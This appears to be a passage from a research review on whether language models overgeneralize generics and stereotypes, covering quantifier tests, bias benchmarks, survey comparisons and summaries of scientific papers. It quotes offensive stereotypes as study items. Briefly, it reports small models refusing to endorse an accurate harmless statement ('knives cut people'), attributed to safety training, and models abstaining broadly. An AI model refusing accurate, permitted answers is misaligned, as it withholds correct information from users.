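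These experiments count against the simplest version of the worry, that models treat "bears" and "all bears" as the same. The two Qwen models had no information about being daxable except what was in the prompt, so this is a fairly clean test of the grammar. But a reading can be weaker than "all" and still be far too strong for a sentence like "mosquitoes carry malaria".

### Measuring the best-fitting quantifier

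Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answers. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, used a method called p-acceptability, which doesn't involve asking the model questions. It relies on how a quantifier changes what a reader expects next. After "some tigers have", a reader expects something that other tigers lack, such as white fur, so "stripes" is more surprising there than after "all tigers have".

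The method tries each quantifier q in front of the sentence, including no quantifier at all, and calculates the average surprisal of the words that express the property. If these are w₁ to wₙ, then

H(q) = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | q and all the words before wᵢ)

The p-acceptable quantifier is the one with the lowest H. In "tigers have stripes", the property consists of one word, so n is 1 and H is just the surprisal of "stripes". With made-up probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

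| Beginning of the sentence | Probability of "stripes" | H in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All tigers have | 1/8 | 3.0 |
| Most tigers have | 1/10 | 3.3 |
| Tigers have | 1/16 | 4.0 |
| Some tigers have | 1/32 | 5.0 |

The p-acceptable quantifier here is "all". The method records only the top-ranked quantifier, so the result would be the same if "all" had ranked above "most" by only a hundredth of a bit.

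To test the method, the researchers built ConGen, a collection of 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit comments, with the text before them. Of these sentences, 970 are generics, and the rest have the quantifier "all", "most" or "some". The researchers used three models that the French company Mistral released in 2023 and 2024. They removed the quantifiers from the sentences that had them and checked whether the method put them back. For each quantifier, the method chose the original most often, and it rarely confused "some" with "all".

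The smallest model was worse at recognizing generics. Without any earlier text, it preferred no quantifier for only 34 percent of them, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Adding 128 tokens of context raised this to 45 percent. But when the researchers removed "no quantifier" from the options, context hardly changed how often each remaining quantifier fitted best. Rachel Sterken argues that the quantity a generic expresses varies with context, so one might have expected a larger change, although shifts in individual sentences could have cancelled out.

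When the only options were "all", "most" and "some", "all" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40 percent of the generics, and "some" was the best fit for about 18 percent. In a much larger collection of generics, "some" was the best fit for 23 percent. The researchers conclude that roughly a fifth of generics are weak, meaning that only a minority of the kind has the property. Most of these weak generics were ordinary claims like "plastics bind heavy metals" and "foods cause acne breakouts", unlike the sentence about mosquitoes and malaria.

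The estimate is useful because philosophers usually discuss weak generics using a few stock examples, but it depends on a rough proxy. The smallest model also chose "some" for "modern day birds descend from dinosaurs", which is true of every bird. "All" is a good fit for "mitochondria are not cells", so the 40 percent for "all" doesn't measure overgeneralization. Measuring that would require checking how many members of each kind have the property.

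The choice of models doesn't seem to have affected the estimate much. When Abassy and colleagues applied the method to six other models, "some" was the best fit for between 19 and 27 percent of ConGen's generics. They also found that "all" generally fit the most prevalent properties and "some" the least prevalent. But a best-fitting quantifier may not be what the generic means. *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities of thousands of generics and quantified sentences and argues that generics don't express quantities at all. If that is right, generics contain no quantifier, even an unspoken one, and the method only finds the quantified sentence closest to each generic.

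### Stereotypes about real and invented groups

The 2024 study also applied p-acceptability to 504 sentences that express stereotypes. About half concerned real groups. The negative ones, such as "liberals are corrupt", came from a collection of offensive posts that annotators had labelled with the stereotypes the posts implied. ChatGPT generated the positive ones, about food and tradition, such as "Spaniards love gazpacho in the summer". The rest concerned invented groups, with negative sentences like "craguils are murderers" and positive ones like "flirels are smart".

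The researchers used only the smallest Mistral model for this test, in its base version and its instruction-tuned version. They also varied how each sentence named the group:

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Plural noun | Craguils are murderers |
| Group word with "people" | Craguil people are murderers |
| "People who are" | People who are craguil are murderers |

"All" usually fitted the negative stereotypes best, and "most" the positive ones. With the wording "people who are", "some" became the most common choice for negative stereotypes about real groups. The wording made much less difference for invented groups, where "all" remained the most common choice. The change for real groups might be partly because "some people who are" is a familiar way to begin a sentence, but that should have affected the results for invented groups in the same way.

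Instruction tuning had a similarly uneven effect. For real groups, the tuned model chose "all" less often and "some" more often than the base model. For negative sentences about invented groups, it still often chose "all", even with the wording "people who are". Tuning may have taught the model to be careful about the groups in its training examples, but not about generalizing. If so, small or newly formed groups would benefit least. A comparison of two versions of one small model can only suggest this.

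Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues attribute the difference between negative and positive stereotypes to striking properties, whose prevalence people are said to overestimate. This is hard to accept for real groups, because the two sets of sentences differ in too many other ways, including how likely they are to anger people. The invented groups allow a better comparison because the researchers combined invented names with both lists of properties. Even there, the negative list includes "smell bad" and "are greedy and stingy with money", which are insulting but not dangerous.

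The researchers also treat the choice of "all" as a measure of bias, and say that an unbiased system should choose "some", sometimes "most" and never "all". But the method didn't offer "few" or "no", so a model that treated "craguils are murderers" as false still had to pick one of the available options.

The model has never read anything about craguils, an invented group, so its choice of "all" must come from the property, the wording and whatever the name resembles. That choice shows how people tend to write when they accuse a group of murder. This is a good reason to think that models learn how prejudiced claims are worded as well as which groups they target, but it isn't yet evidence of a belief about how many craguils kill people. Low surprisal, which means that the model gives a sentence a high probability, doesn't imply agreement either, since people also quote stereotypes to object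 to them.

### What makes a model accept a generic?

Researchers can also test when a model accepts a generic, rather than how strong a claim it takes the generic to make. Abassy and colleagues had twelve models rate the 84 sentences from Ryu's experiment with people and 732 generics from ConGen. The models included six small open ones, larger ones such as GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models from 2026.

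The models combined prevalence and cue validity much as people do. Higher values of either made a generic more acceptable, and cue validity mattered most for rare properties. Of 48 estimates of this pattern, 43 were in the same direction as in people, though only 14 of those were statistically significant. The two factors explained between 3 and 42 percent of the variance in a model's ratings of sentences that attribute a feature to a kind, compared with 55 percent for people.

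The models also favoured characteristic properties. This helps explain their response to "Canadians are right-handed", which Ryu's equation gets wrong. Most of the larger models rejected the sentence, and nearly all twelve rated being right-handed as not characteristic of Canadians. Seven of the twelve rated properties like laying eggs (for ducks) as more characteristic than properties like having a radio (for cars), even after the researchers controlled for prevalence. The other five showed no clear difference, so some models may partly be using "characteristic" as another word for "common".

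To find out what else mattered, the researchers asked the six small models to explain their ratings. Explanations for rejecting a generic were especially likely to contain words like "all", "incorrect", "generalization" and "implies all". The researchers therefore added ratings of the sentence's factual accuracy and of "overreach", meaning whether it claimed more than the facts support. Accuracy was the best predictor of acceptance in almost every model. It also accounted for most of what the other factors had explained, apparently because models rate a statement as more accurate when the property is common or characteristic.

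This may partly result from how the researchers asked. "How acceptable is this sentence?" and "How factually accurate is this statement?" are similar questions with the same scale, so a model could easily treat them as one. Models did distinguish them to some extent, since they rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated as accurate.

A further experiment tested whether these factors influence the judgment or only go along with it. For each factor, the researchers found the direction in which a small model's hidden states changed as its rating of that factor went up, with the other factors held constant. Then, while the model read the question about acceptability, they pushed its hidden state in that direction. This shows how much a push of a standard size changed the rating of acceptability, on a scale from −3 to +3:

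| Direction of the push | Change in the rating, across six models |
|---|---|
| More accurate | +0.59 to +2.50 |
| More prevalent | +0.47 to +1.82 |
| Higher cue validity | +0.30 to +1.81 |
| More characteristic | +0.18 to +1.52 |
| More striking | +0.22 to +0.51 |
| More overreaching | −0.88 to −0.11 |
| Random | −0.09 to +0.11 |

The push for overreach lowered the rating in all six models, which is some reassurance that the method doesn't simply make models give higher numbers. The researchers also tried smaller, more realistic pushes that moved the hidden state only as far as real sentences differ from one another. Accuracy still changed the rating by up to 1.8 points, while strikingness changed it by no more than 0.07.

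Abassy and colleagues did not test social groups systematically and say that this remains to be done. But Ryu's sentences include a few about people, such as "engineers are male" and "teachers are female". On average, all twelve models accepted such sentences less readily than the equation predicts. They agreed that most engineers are male but rated "engineers are male" as inaccurate and overreaching. People show the same tendency, but less strongly.

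These ratings could arise because the models take the generic to mean more than "most engineers are male", or because their developers trained them to avoid endorsing stereotypes. A model that takes "engineers are male" to cover every engineer will reject the sentence when asked to judge it, which looks like moderation. But if a user states the sentence as a fact and asks about a new engineer, the same reading leads the model to conclude that the engineer is a man. A model that rejects stereotypes when asked about them may therefore still overgeneralize from a stereotype in a prompt.

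### Do models treat danger as special?

The two studies seem to disagree about striking properties. In the Mistral study, negative stereotypes were associated with "all". In the study by Abassy and colleagues, every model identified carrying malaria as more alarming than having stripes, but a property's danger had almost no effect on whether the model accepted a generic. Leslie's theory predicts that danger matters more for rare properties, but the study did not find this.

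The models' age is unlikely to be the main reason. The twelve models include a later version of the instruction-tuned Mistral model from the stereotype test, and danger had no clear effect on its ratings either. Instruction tuning could still matter, because all the models whose ratings Abassy and colleagues analysed respond to requests, while the Mistral study also included a base model. Five of the six small models rejected "knives cut people", although all six rated it as accurate. The researchers suggest that safety training makes small models reluctant to endorse some statements about harm. This reluctance could hide a tendency to endorse statements more readily when they describe something dangerous.

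More basically, the studies measured different things. The ratings show how readily a model accepts a generic, and p-acceptability shows which quantifier makes the generic's property least surprising. Both results could be correct, because a model could give danger no weight when deciding whether to accept "craguils are murderers" and still expect anyone who says this to mean all craguils. People may be similar, since danger had little effect on how they rated generics about alien groups.

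The sentences also had different subjects. Most of those in the ratings study were about animals, plants and objects, and people may write about a dangerous animal without the hostility they direct at a group of people. "Sharks attack swimmers" is a warning, whereas "craguils are murderers" is an accusation, and writers may be more inclined to say "all" when making an accusation. A model that learned from both kinds of text could associate "all" with accusations rather than with danger in general.

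Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same base and instruction-tuned models matched sentences about animals, real groups and invented groups. Each subject would appear with a dangerous property, an insulting but harmless one, and a pleasant one, all equally rare. If the models predicted "all" as strongly for the insults as for the dangerous properties, hostility would be a better explanation than danger. Ratings of the same sentences would show whether the models that predict "all" are also more likely to accept the claim.

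## How can one measure a model's overgeneralized beliefs about groups?

A model that rejects "engineers are male" may still assume that an engineer in a story is a man. Asking whether it agrees with a generic therefore tests only part of what people mean by a stereotype. Researchers may want to measure at least four things, shown here with an imaginary model's answers about an invented town called Orvel:

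| Target | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the generic | Are people from Orvel stubborn? | No, people differ everywhere |
| Stated prevalence | What percentage of them are stubborn? | 30 |
| Inference about one member | Mira is from Orvel. How likely is she to be stubborn? | 75 percent |
| Essentialism | A baby born in Orvel grows up elsewhere. Will she be stubborn? | No more than her new neighbours |

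If the true figure is 30 percent, the model should also have given 30 percent for Mira, because it had no information about her except where she comes from. A test with only the other three questions would find no error, but the 75 percent answer could matter a lot to Mira if the model were screening her job application.

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of questioning GPT-4o mini and a Llama model. When the models answered as a member of a social group, a classifier mostly identified the group no better than chance, except on personality. When the models instead predicted how members of a group would answer, the classifier identified the group over 90 percent of the time on several subjects. It identified the group from GPT-4o mini's predictions about personality 99.9 percent of the time, far more often than from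 people's predictions.

### Generic beliefs and percentages

Hammond and Cimpian (2017), in *Investigating the cognitive structure of stereotypes*, tested whether a percentage is just a more precise way of stating the belief behind a generic. Participants rated their agreement with generics such as "lawyers are greedy", estimated what percentage of the group had the trait, and judged how likely an unfamiliar member was to have it. Hammond and Cimpian then compared how well the first two answers predicted the third.

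Cimpian, in *Generics and Stereotypes*, a set of slides, gives the results of all four studies. The numbers below show how strongly each belief predicted the judgment, with the other belief held constant:

| Study | What people judged | Generic belief | Estimated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (97 people) | Whether a group member has the trait | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 2 (185 people) | The same, with other stereotypes | 0.46 | 0.33 |
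| 3 (98 people) | The same | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 3 (96 people) | Whether an animal or object has a feature | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 4 (177 people) | Whether a member's trait is due to biology | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Agreement with the generic was always a better predictor than the percentage for social groups, but the percentage was better for ducks, barns and sharks. This is a reason to be careful about applying tests on animals to people. In the last study, generic beliefs also predicted biological explanations better than percentage beliefs did, although neither predicted them well.

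These are correlations, so they don't show that the generic belief causes the judgment. In the first study, people gave their agreement and their judgments on the same seven-point scale but gave percentages on a slider. Similar scales tend to produce similar answers. When the second study used a slider for generic beliefs too, the advantage remained but shrank from 0.20 to 0.13.

If researchers had asked these participants only for percentages, they would have missed the better predictor of how people judged individuals. Models may not work the same way, so it is safest to measure both and test which one predicts a model's other answers.

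### Association benchmarks

The best-known early tests measured none of the four targets directly. StereoSet gave a model a sentence about a group with three possible endings, of which one fit a stereotype, one went against it, and one made no sense. CrowS-Pairs used pairs of sentences that differed mainly in the group they mentioned. In both tests, a model counted as unbiased if it preferred the stereotyped version half of the time. BBQ, a later test, described two people and asked, for instance, which was bad at maths. When the description didn't settle the question, the right answer was that there was not enough information.

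*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics faulted StereoSet and similar work for not defining "stereotype" precisely. The 50 percent standard is also doubtful, because a sentence can be more probable for reasons unrelated to belief, such as containing a more common word. BBQ has a clearer standard, but it became too easy. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98 percent of the ambiguous questions.

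A high score of this kind may mostly reflect a habit of declining to answer. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) ran more than a million prompts on 30 models and found that instruction tuning mainly made models abstain. Abstaining is right when a question has no answer, but it reveals little about what a model will assume when a user's request forces it to.

Newer association tests are much larger. *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) uses a set of 876,000 sentences that combine descriptions with 40 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. The researchers scored the sentences by perplexity, which rises with average surprisal. They also had the models write character profiles for people with various names, and found that the same groups were linked to the same stereotypes in both tasks. Larger models wrote more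 stereotyped profiles, even when told not to. The profiles are better evidence than probabilities alone because they show that the associations affect what a model writes. But the test still compares groups only with each other, so it can show that a model links a trait to one group more than to another, but not that the model overstates a real difference.

### Comparing models with surveys

To tell whether a model overstates what a group is like, researchers need facts about the group. Jeoung and colleagues used a large American election survey in which Democrats and Republicans placed themselves on scales from 1 to 7. One scale ran from support for a government health insurance plan to support for private insurance. They asked six models to place each party on the same scales and compared the models' answers with the averages of the party members' own answers.

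They summarized the exaggeration with a number called γ (gamma). For the party with the higher average,

predicted average = real average + γ × (real average − other party's real average)

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. Suppose Republicans really average 4.5 on some question and Democrats 3.5. These are the predictions that follow from the average values of γ in the study:

| Who predicts | γ | Predicted Republican average |
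|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 0.44 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.39 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini | 1.66 | 6.16 |

People exaggerate the difference between the parties, and the models exaggerated it more. But γ varied a great deal between questions, so the averages are rough. The questions also differed slightly, because the survey asked party members for their own positions, while the models had to give the position of "the Republican Party", which could mean its politicians or its platform. The people who made predictions faced the same ambiguity, so comparing the models with them is fairer than comparing the models with the party members' own answers.

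Another method is to have a model invent members of a group and count their traits. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write profiles of people, including their politics. When the prompt asked for baby boomers, Llama 3.1 70B made all of them conservative and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 90 percent conservative. GPT-4o mini made 82 percent of them liberal, but it also made nearly everyone else liberal.

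Wang and colleagues distinguish two standards, equal treatment of groups and the real distribution in the population. GPT-4o mini comes close to equal treatment but is far from the real distribution. Under either standard, counting profiles may show only the model's best guess. If a model estimates that 55 percent of baby boomers are conservative and always writes the most likely answer, every baby boomer it describes will be conservative.

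Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) partly avoid this in *When Synthetic Users Fail* by also asking for the probability of each possible answer. They described real survey respondents to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, by age, sex, education and other characteristics, and asked how each person had answered. This tests what models infer about individuals rather than the prevalence they state. The survey data came from the United States and from 63 countries.

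For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a characteristic such as political leaning explained:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

In one extreme case, political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Excluding one set of results in which most answers were unusable, the models' percentage exceeded the real one by a median of 3 to 14 points, depending on the model, the survey and the type of prompt. The excess appeared both when the models gave probabilities and when they gave single answers, and it was no smaller in the larger models.

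η² can be high because the gaps between group averages are large or because the answers within each group vary little. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.2 points on average and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7. Group membership then explains 2 percent of the variation. If a model gets both averages right but reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.1, group membership explains 50 percent. The models in this study seem to have both understated the variation within groups and exaggerated the gaps between them, which they inflated two- to fourfold.

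Two other studies of simulated survey answers support this. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) measures how often a model's version of a person is closer to the middle of that person's demographic group than the real person was. The rate was 55 to 83 percent, against a baseline of 50 percent. *Population Fidelity* (2026) shows that accuracy alone is a poor measure, because a model can score well while being wrong about how groups differ. In 157 of 164 comparisons, a method that ignored demographics and predicted the survey's overall average for every group was at least as accurate as the models.

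### Models that deny a stereotype and act on it

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with words. A model's reaction time isn't informative here, so the researchers gave the model a shuffled list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and told it to write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype plus the share of Ben's words that do, minus 1. A score of 0 means the assignment was even, and 1 means it was fully stereotyped.

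In one example, GPT-4 assigned school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were in science and mathematics, which gives a bias score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another example, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1. Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, there was significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, although GPT-4 had shown almost none on standard benchmarks.

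A second task asked models to make decisions, for example by writing short profiles of Julia and Ben and then choosing who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The standard was a 50–50 split, and the models again departed from it for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though less strongly. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applies the decision task to medicine and reports that about 66 percent of valid decisions went against the disadvantaged group.

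These tasks have the same problem as the invented profiles. A model that considers Ben only slightly more likely to want the management workshop may choose him every time. Word pairings are even harder to interpret, because the instructions give a model only associations to go on. Someone who knows the stereotype but thinks it's false could complete the list the same way. The decisions are more worrying because a user might act on them, but they don't show what share of women the model thinks could run a management workshop.

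The scores also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word task on fifteen of the stereotypes:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
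| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Claude provides better evidence of reasoning's effect. Apsel and Jones also tested words like "cause", which is neutral in itself but tends to appear near words for bad things. Reasoning didn't reduce those associations, so it apparently doesn't make models rely less on associations in general. One explanation for the low scores is that a reasoning model detects a sensitive subject and evens out its answers. If so, a model with a low score might still show the same assumptions in a task that looks harmless.

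### Members who all sound alike

A model can also overgeneralize by describing a group's members as too similar, even without attaching any particular trait to the group. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested for this homogeneity bias in 52,000 texts by GPT-3.5 about men and women from four American ethnic groups. The texts were about 30 words each and included stories, biographies and social media profiles. Another model turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar these lists were within each group.

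Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. Compared with texts about White Americans, the difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations means that a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60 percent of the time.

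The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice", which suggests that the label "African American" may lead the model to write a story about race. "White American" may add little to a story, because American writers often don't mention that a character is white. The model's output would still reflect a stereotype, but one about the purpose of stories with African American characters, and the model might not represent African Americans as similar to one another in other ways.

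The result held under six other measures of similarity. But the analysis treated pairs of texts as independent observations, even though 500 texts produce 124,750 pairs and each text appears in 499 of them. This makes small differences, especially the one between women and men, look much more certain than they are.

Later work has weakened the case. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the bias in GPT-4 varied a lot with the situation and the prompt, and suggests that earlier results may be artifacts of the models used to turn texts into numbers. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025) tested six models and found the bias in the similarity of their texts, but the models' uncertainty about the next token barely differed between groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026),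 which studies sameness in models' writing generally, found that answers to one prompt score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas. This matters less when comparing groups, because every group shares the high baseline, but the measure may still reflect wording more than ideas.

When men are the standard of comparison, a further question is whether the model treats men as people in general. Psychologists have argued that people do this, while thinking of women specifically as women. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) compared human concreteness ratings of about 100,000 words and phrases with how strongly 12 language models associate each one with women or men. It found a related pattern in all 12 models, with more abstract terms more closely associated with men. The tenth of terms most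 associated with women had an average concreteness of 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.83 for the tenth most associated with men.

The average correlation between gender association and concreteness was −0.174, against a standard of zero, so gender association explains about 3 percent of the variation in concreteness. This pattern is consistent but weak, and it concerns concepts, not people. It doesn't show that a model interprets "person" as "man" or treats women as worse at reasoning. A more direct test of male defaults would be to request stories about "a person" or "a neighbour" and count how many are about men.

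### Questionnaires about essences

Researchers have studied essentialism in models much less than associations. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which describes a way to give models psychological questionnaires, comes closest to testing it. One of the questionnaires covers beliefs about gender and sex, with separate scores for upbringing and uniformity, among others. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each completed it 5,750 times while playing women and men of five ethnicities. Qwen gave significantly more conservative answers than the other two on both upbringing and uniformity.

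The roles make the result hard to interpret. A model that plays an Asian man may give the answers it predicts an Asian man would give, which would reflect a stereotype about Asian men's opinions rather than an essentialist belief about gender. The models are also compared only with each other, so the result can't show whether any of them is too essentialist.

A more general problem with questionnaires is that models may choose answers because they are socially desirable. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires, and finds that the main way models differ is substantially related to how socially desirable the answers are. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality correlate with one another as psychological theory predicts. This is encouraging,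 but a model that always picked the most respectable answer might produce much the same correlations.

Questions about particular cases, like those psychologists ask children, are probably better. The socially acceptable answer is less obvious when the question is whether an adopted baby will take after its birth mother. Another format, from Hammond and Cimpian's last study, is to describe a person who has the trait and ask how much the trait is due to biology.

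### Refusals, wording and real differences

Refusals can distort any of these scores. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gives a stereotyped answer to 30 of the other 40. It stereotypes in 75 percent of its answers but in only 30 percent of all cases. Reporting only one of these figures can make the model look much worse or much better. In Bai and colleagues' decision task, models refused about 20 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues disregarded one small model's probabilities for the international survey because 85 percent of its output was invalid.

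The prompt's wording also affects the result. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) shows that models' choices of "he" or "she", and how closely those choices follow cultural stereotypes, shift with the surrounding context. One prompt is therefore not enough to establish a stable belief. Measuring a belief's depth is a separate task, which involves testing whether the belief survives counterevidence.

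Test results can also be misleading when the items are familiar to the model. Old benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers may be in the model's training data. A model may also recognize a famous stereotype even if it wasn't trained on the test. In Apsel and Jones's study, reasoning reduced bias most for associations between race and guilt and between gender and careers, both of which are widely discussed, and had almost no effect on associations with skin tone. Tests that use only well-known stereotypes could therefore underestimate a model's bias.

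The hardest problem is that groups do differ. Red hair is a stereotype of the Irish, and Jeoung and colleagues give its real prevalence as about 10 percent among people of Irish descent and under 2 percent worldwide. A test that requires equal treatment would fail both a model that correctly links red hair with Irish people and one that estimates that 40 percent of Irish people are red-haired, even though only the second has overgeneralized.

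Bordalo and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain how such mistakes arise. They call a trait representative of a group if its frequency in that group is high relative to its frequency in a comparison group. Red hair, for example, is at least 5 times as common among the Irish as in the comparison group. People give representative traits too much weight, so a stereotype can start from a real difference and still be badly wrong about how many members have the trait.

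A model that estimates percentages accurately may still hold overgeneralized beliefs. In a dispute among psychologists over whether stereotypes are accurate, Bian and Cimpian argued that people's estimates reveal little about their generic beliefs, which are only loosely connected to statistics. SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* replied that Bian and Cimpian had offered no evidence that most stereotypes are generic. Hammond and Cimpian's results are some evidence that they are, if the core of a stereotype is the beliefs that best predict judgments about individuals. The dispute is another reason to test models in both ways, comparing their percentage estimates with statistics and their acceptance of generics with people's ratings of the same sentences.

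### A worked test

Suppose researchers want to test a chatbot on an invented group and a real one. The invented group is the Brelvans, whose island is next to that of the Tesks. The chatbot reads that 60 percent of Brelvans and 40 percent of Tesks prefer to pay for doctors privately, and that people on both islands get their view from the clinics where they grew up. The real group is Republicans, compared with Democrats, and the trait is preferring private health insurance to a government plan. The researchers give the chatbot no figures for Republicans or Democrats because they want to find out what it has already learned.

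Each question goes into a new conversation, so that the chatbot can't make its answers agree with one another. The researchers use twenty wordings, count refusals separately and ask for probabilities rather than a yes or no. In half of the conversations they swap the names of the two invented groups, so that the sound of "Brelvan" makes no difference. These are made-up average answers, and the survey shares for the two parties are made up too:

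| Question | Brelvans: standard | Brelvans: answer | Republicans: standard | Republicans: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the generic (−3 to +3) | +0.5 | +0.4 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Percentage of the group with the preference | 60 | 62 | 60 | 78 |
| Percentage of the comparison group | 40 | 41 | 20 | 12 |
| Probability for "Person Y", a member | 62 | 85 | 78 | 80 |
| Probability for a child born to members but raised in the other group | 41 | 58 | No exact value | 25 |

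The chatbot's agreement with a sentence is compared with people's ratings of the same sentence. For the Brelvans, the standard is +0.5, a rough interpolation between the average ratings that Hermans and colleagues found at 50 and 75 percent. The chatbot's answer about Person Y is compared with the percentage the chatbot itself gave for the group. This second comparison separates a wrong belief about the group from a faulty inference about the individual, and it can be made even where no statistics exist.

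With the Brelvans, the chatbot repeats the percentages almost correctly but adds 23 points when it judges one person. With the Republicans, it adds only 2 points, but it overstates the share who hold the view by 18 points and the gap between the parties by 26. It also rejects the generic about Republicans, although people mildly agree with it. Testing only whether the chatbot accepts generics would make it look especially cautious about Republicans, even though it exaggerates how many of them share the view.

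The last question needs a score that takes account of the percentages the chatbot gave:

birth score = (answer for the child − percentage for the group that raised her) ÷ (percentage for her birth group − percentage for the group that raised her)

The score ranges from 0, if only upbringing counts, to 1, if only birth does. For the Brelvans it is (58 − 41) ÷ (62 − 41), or about 0.8, even though in the description the preference comes from local clinics. For the Republicans it is (25 − 12) ÷ (78 − 12), or about 0.2. Biology may have some influence on political views, so nobody knows exactly what the Republican score should be, and it is more useful for comparing models than for judging one. To test whether the trait seems fixed, the researchers could also ask about an adult Brelvan who has lived among the Tesks for thirty years.

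To isolate the effect of a generic, researchers could add the sentence "Brelvans prefer to pay for doctors privately" to the description and repeat the Brelvan questions. If the stated percentage stays at 62 while the probability for Person Y rises from 85 to 95, the generic has changed how the chatbot judges individuals but not its estimate for the group. A test that included only the percentage question would miss this effect.

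## Do models keep the qualifications in the text they are given?

Even a model that has learned accurate information about a group can mislead readers by dropping the qualifications from a text it summarizes. Suppose a user pastes in a study of 300 Belgian students in which the women reported somewhat more anxiety about maths than the men. The summary "women are anxious about maths" leaves out the sample, the comparison and the size of the difference, and turns a finding about particular people into a generic statement about women. Researchers have mostly tested for such changes with medical and psychological findings, so the results are only indirect evidence about stereotypes.

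### Summaries of scientific papers

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, all of which now have successors. They wrote 4,300 of the summaries from 200 abstracts in leading journals and the other 600 from 100 full medical articles.

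Coders classified a text's conclusions as broad if they included at least one generic, one result in the present tense or one recommendation. A summary counted as broader than its source if it changed "the treatment reduced pain" to "the treatment reduces pain", or if it added that doctors should offer the treatment. In a more serious case, an abstract reported that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the dose, the period and the placebo.

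Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. These are the numbers for the models' summaries of the same abstracts, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

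The instruction to be accurate made every model that received it, except Claude, more likely to write broad summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. Length could also be responsible, because one broad claim is enough to classify a whole summary as broad, and longer summaries can contain more claims. If each claim independently had a 20 percent chance of being broad, 49 percent of summaries with three claims would be broad, and 74 percent of those with six.

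The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. The paper's abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations than the experts', but the figure, 4.85, is an odds ratio. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 68 percent for the models, or a little over twice as many. The comparison also left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. The experts were writing for other doctors, and university press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have compared less well with the models.

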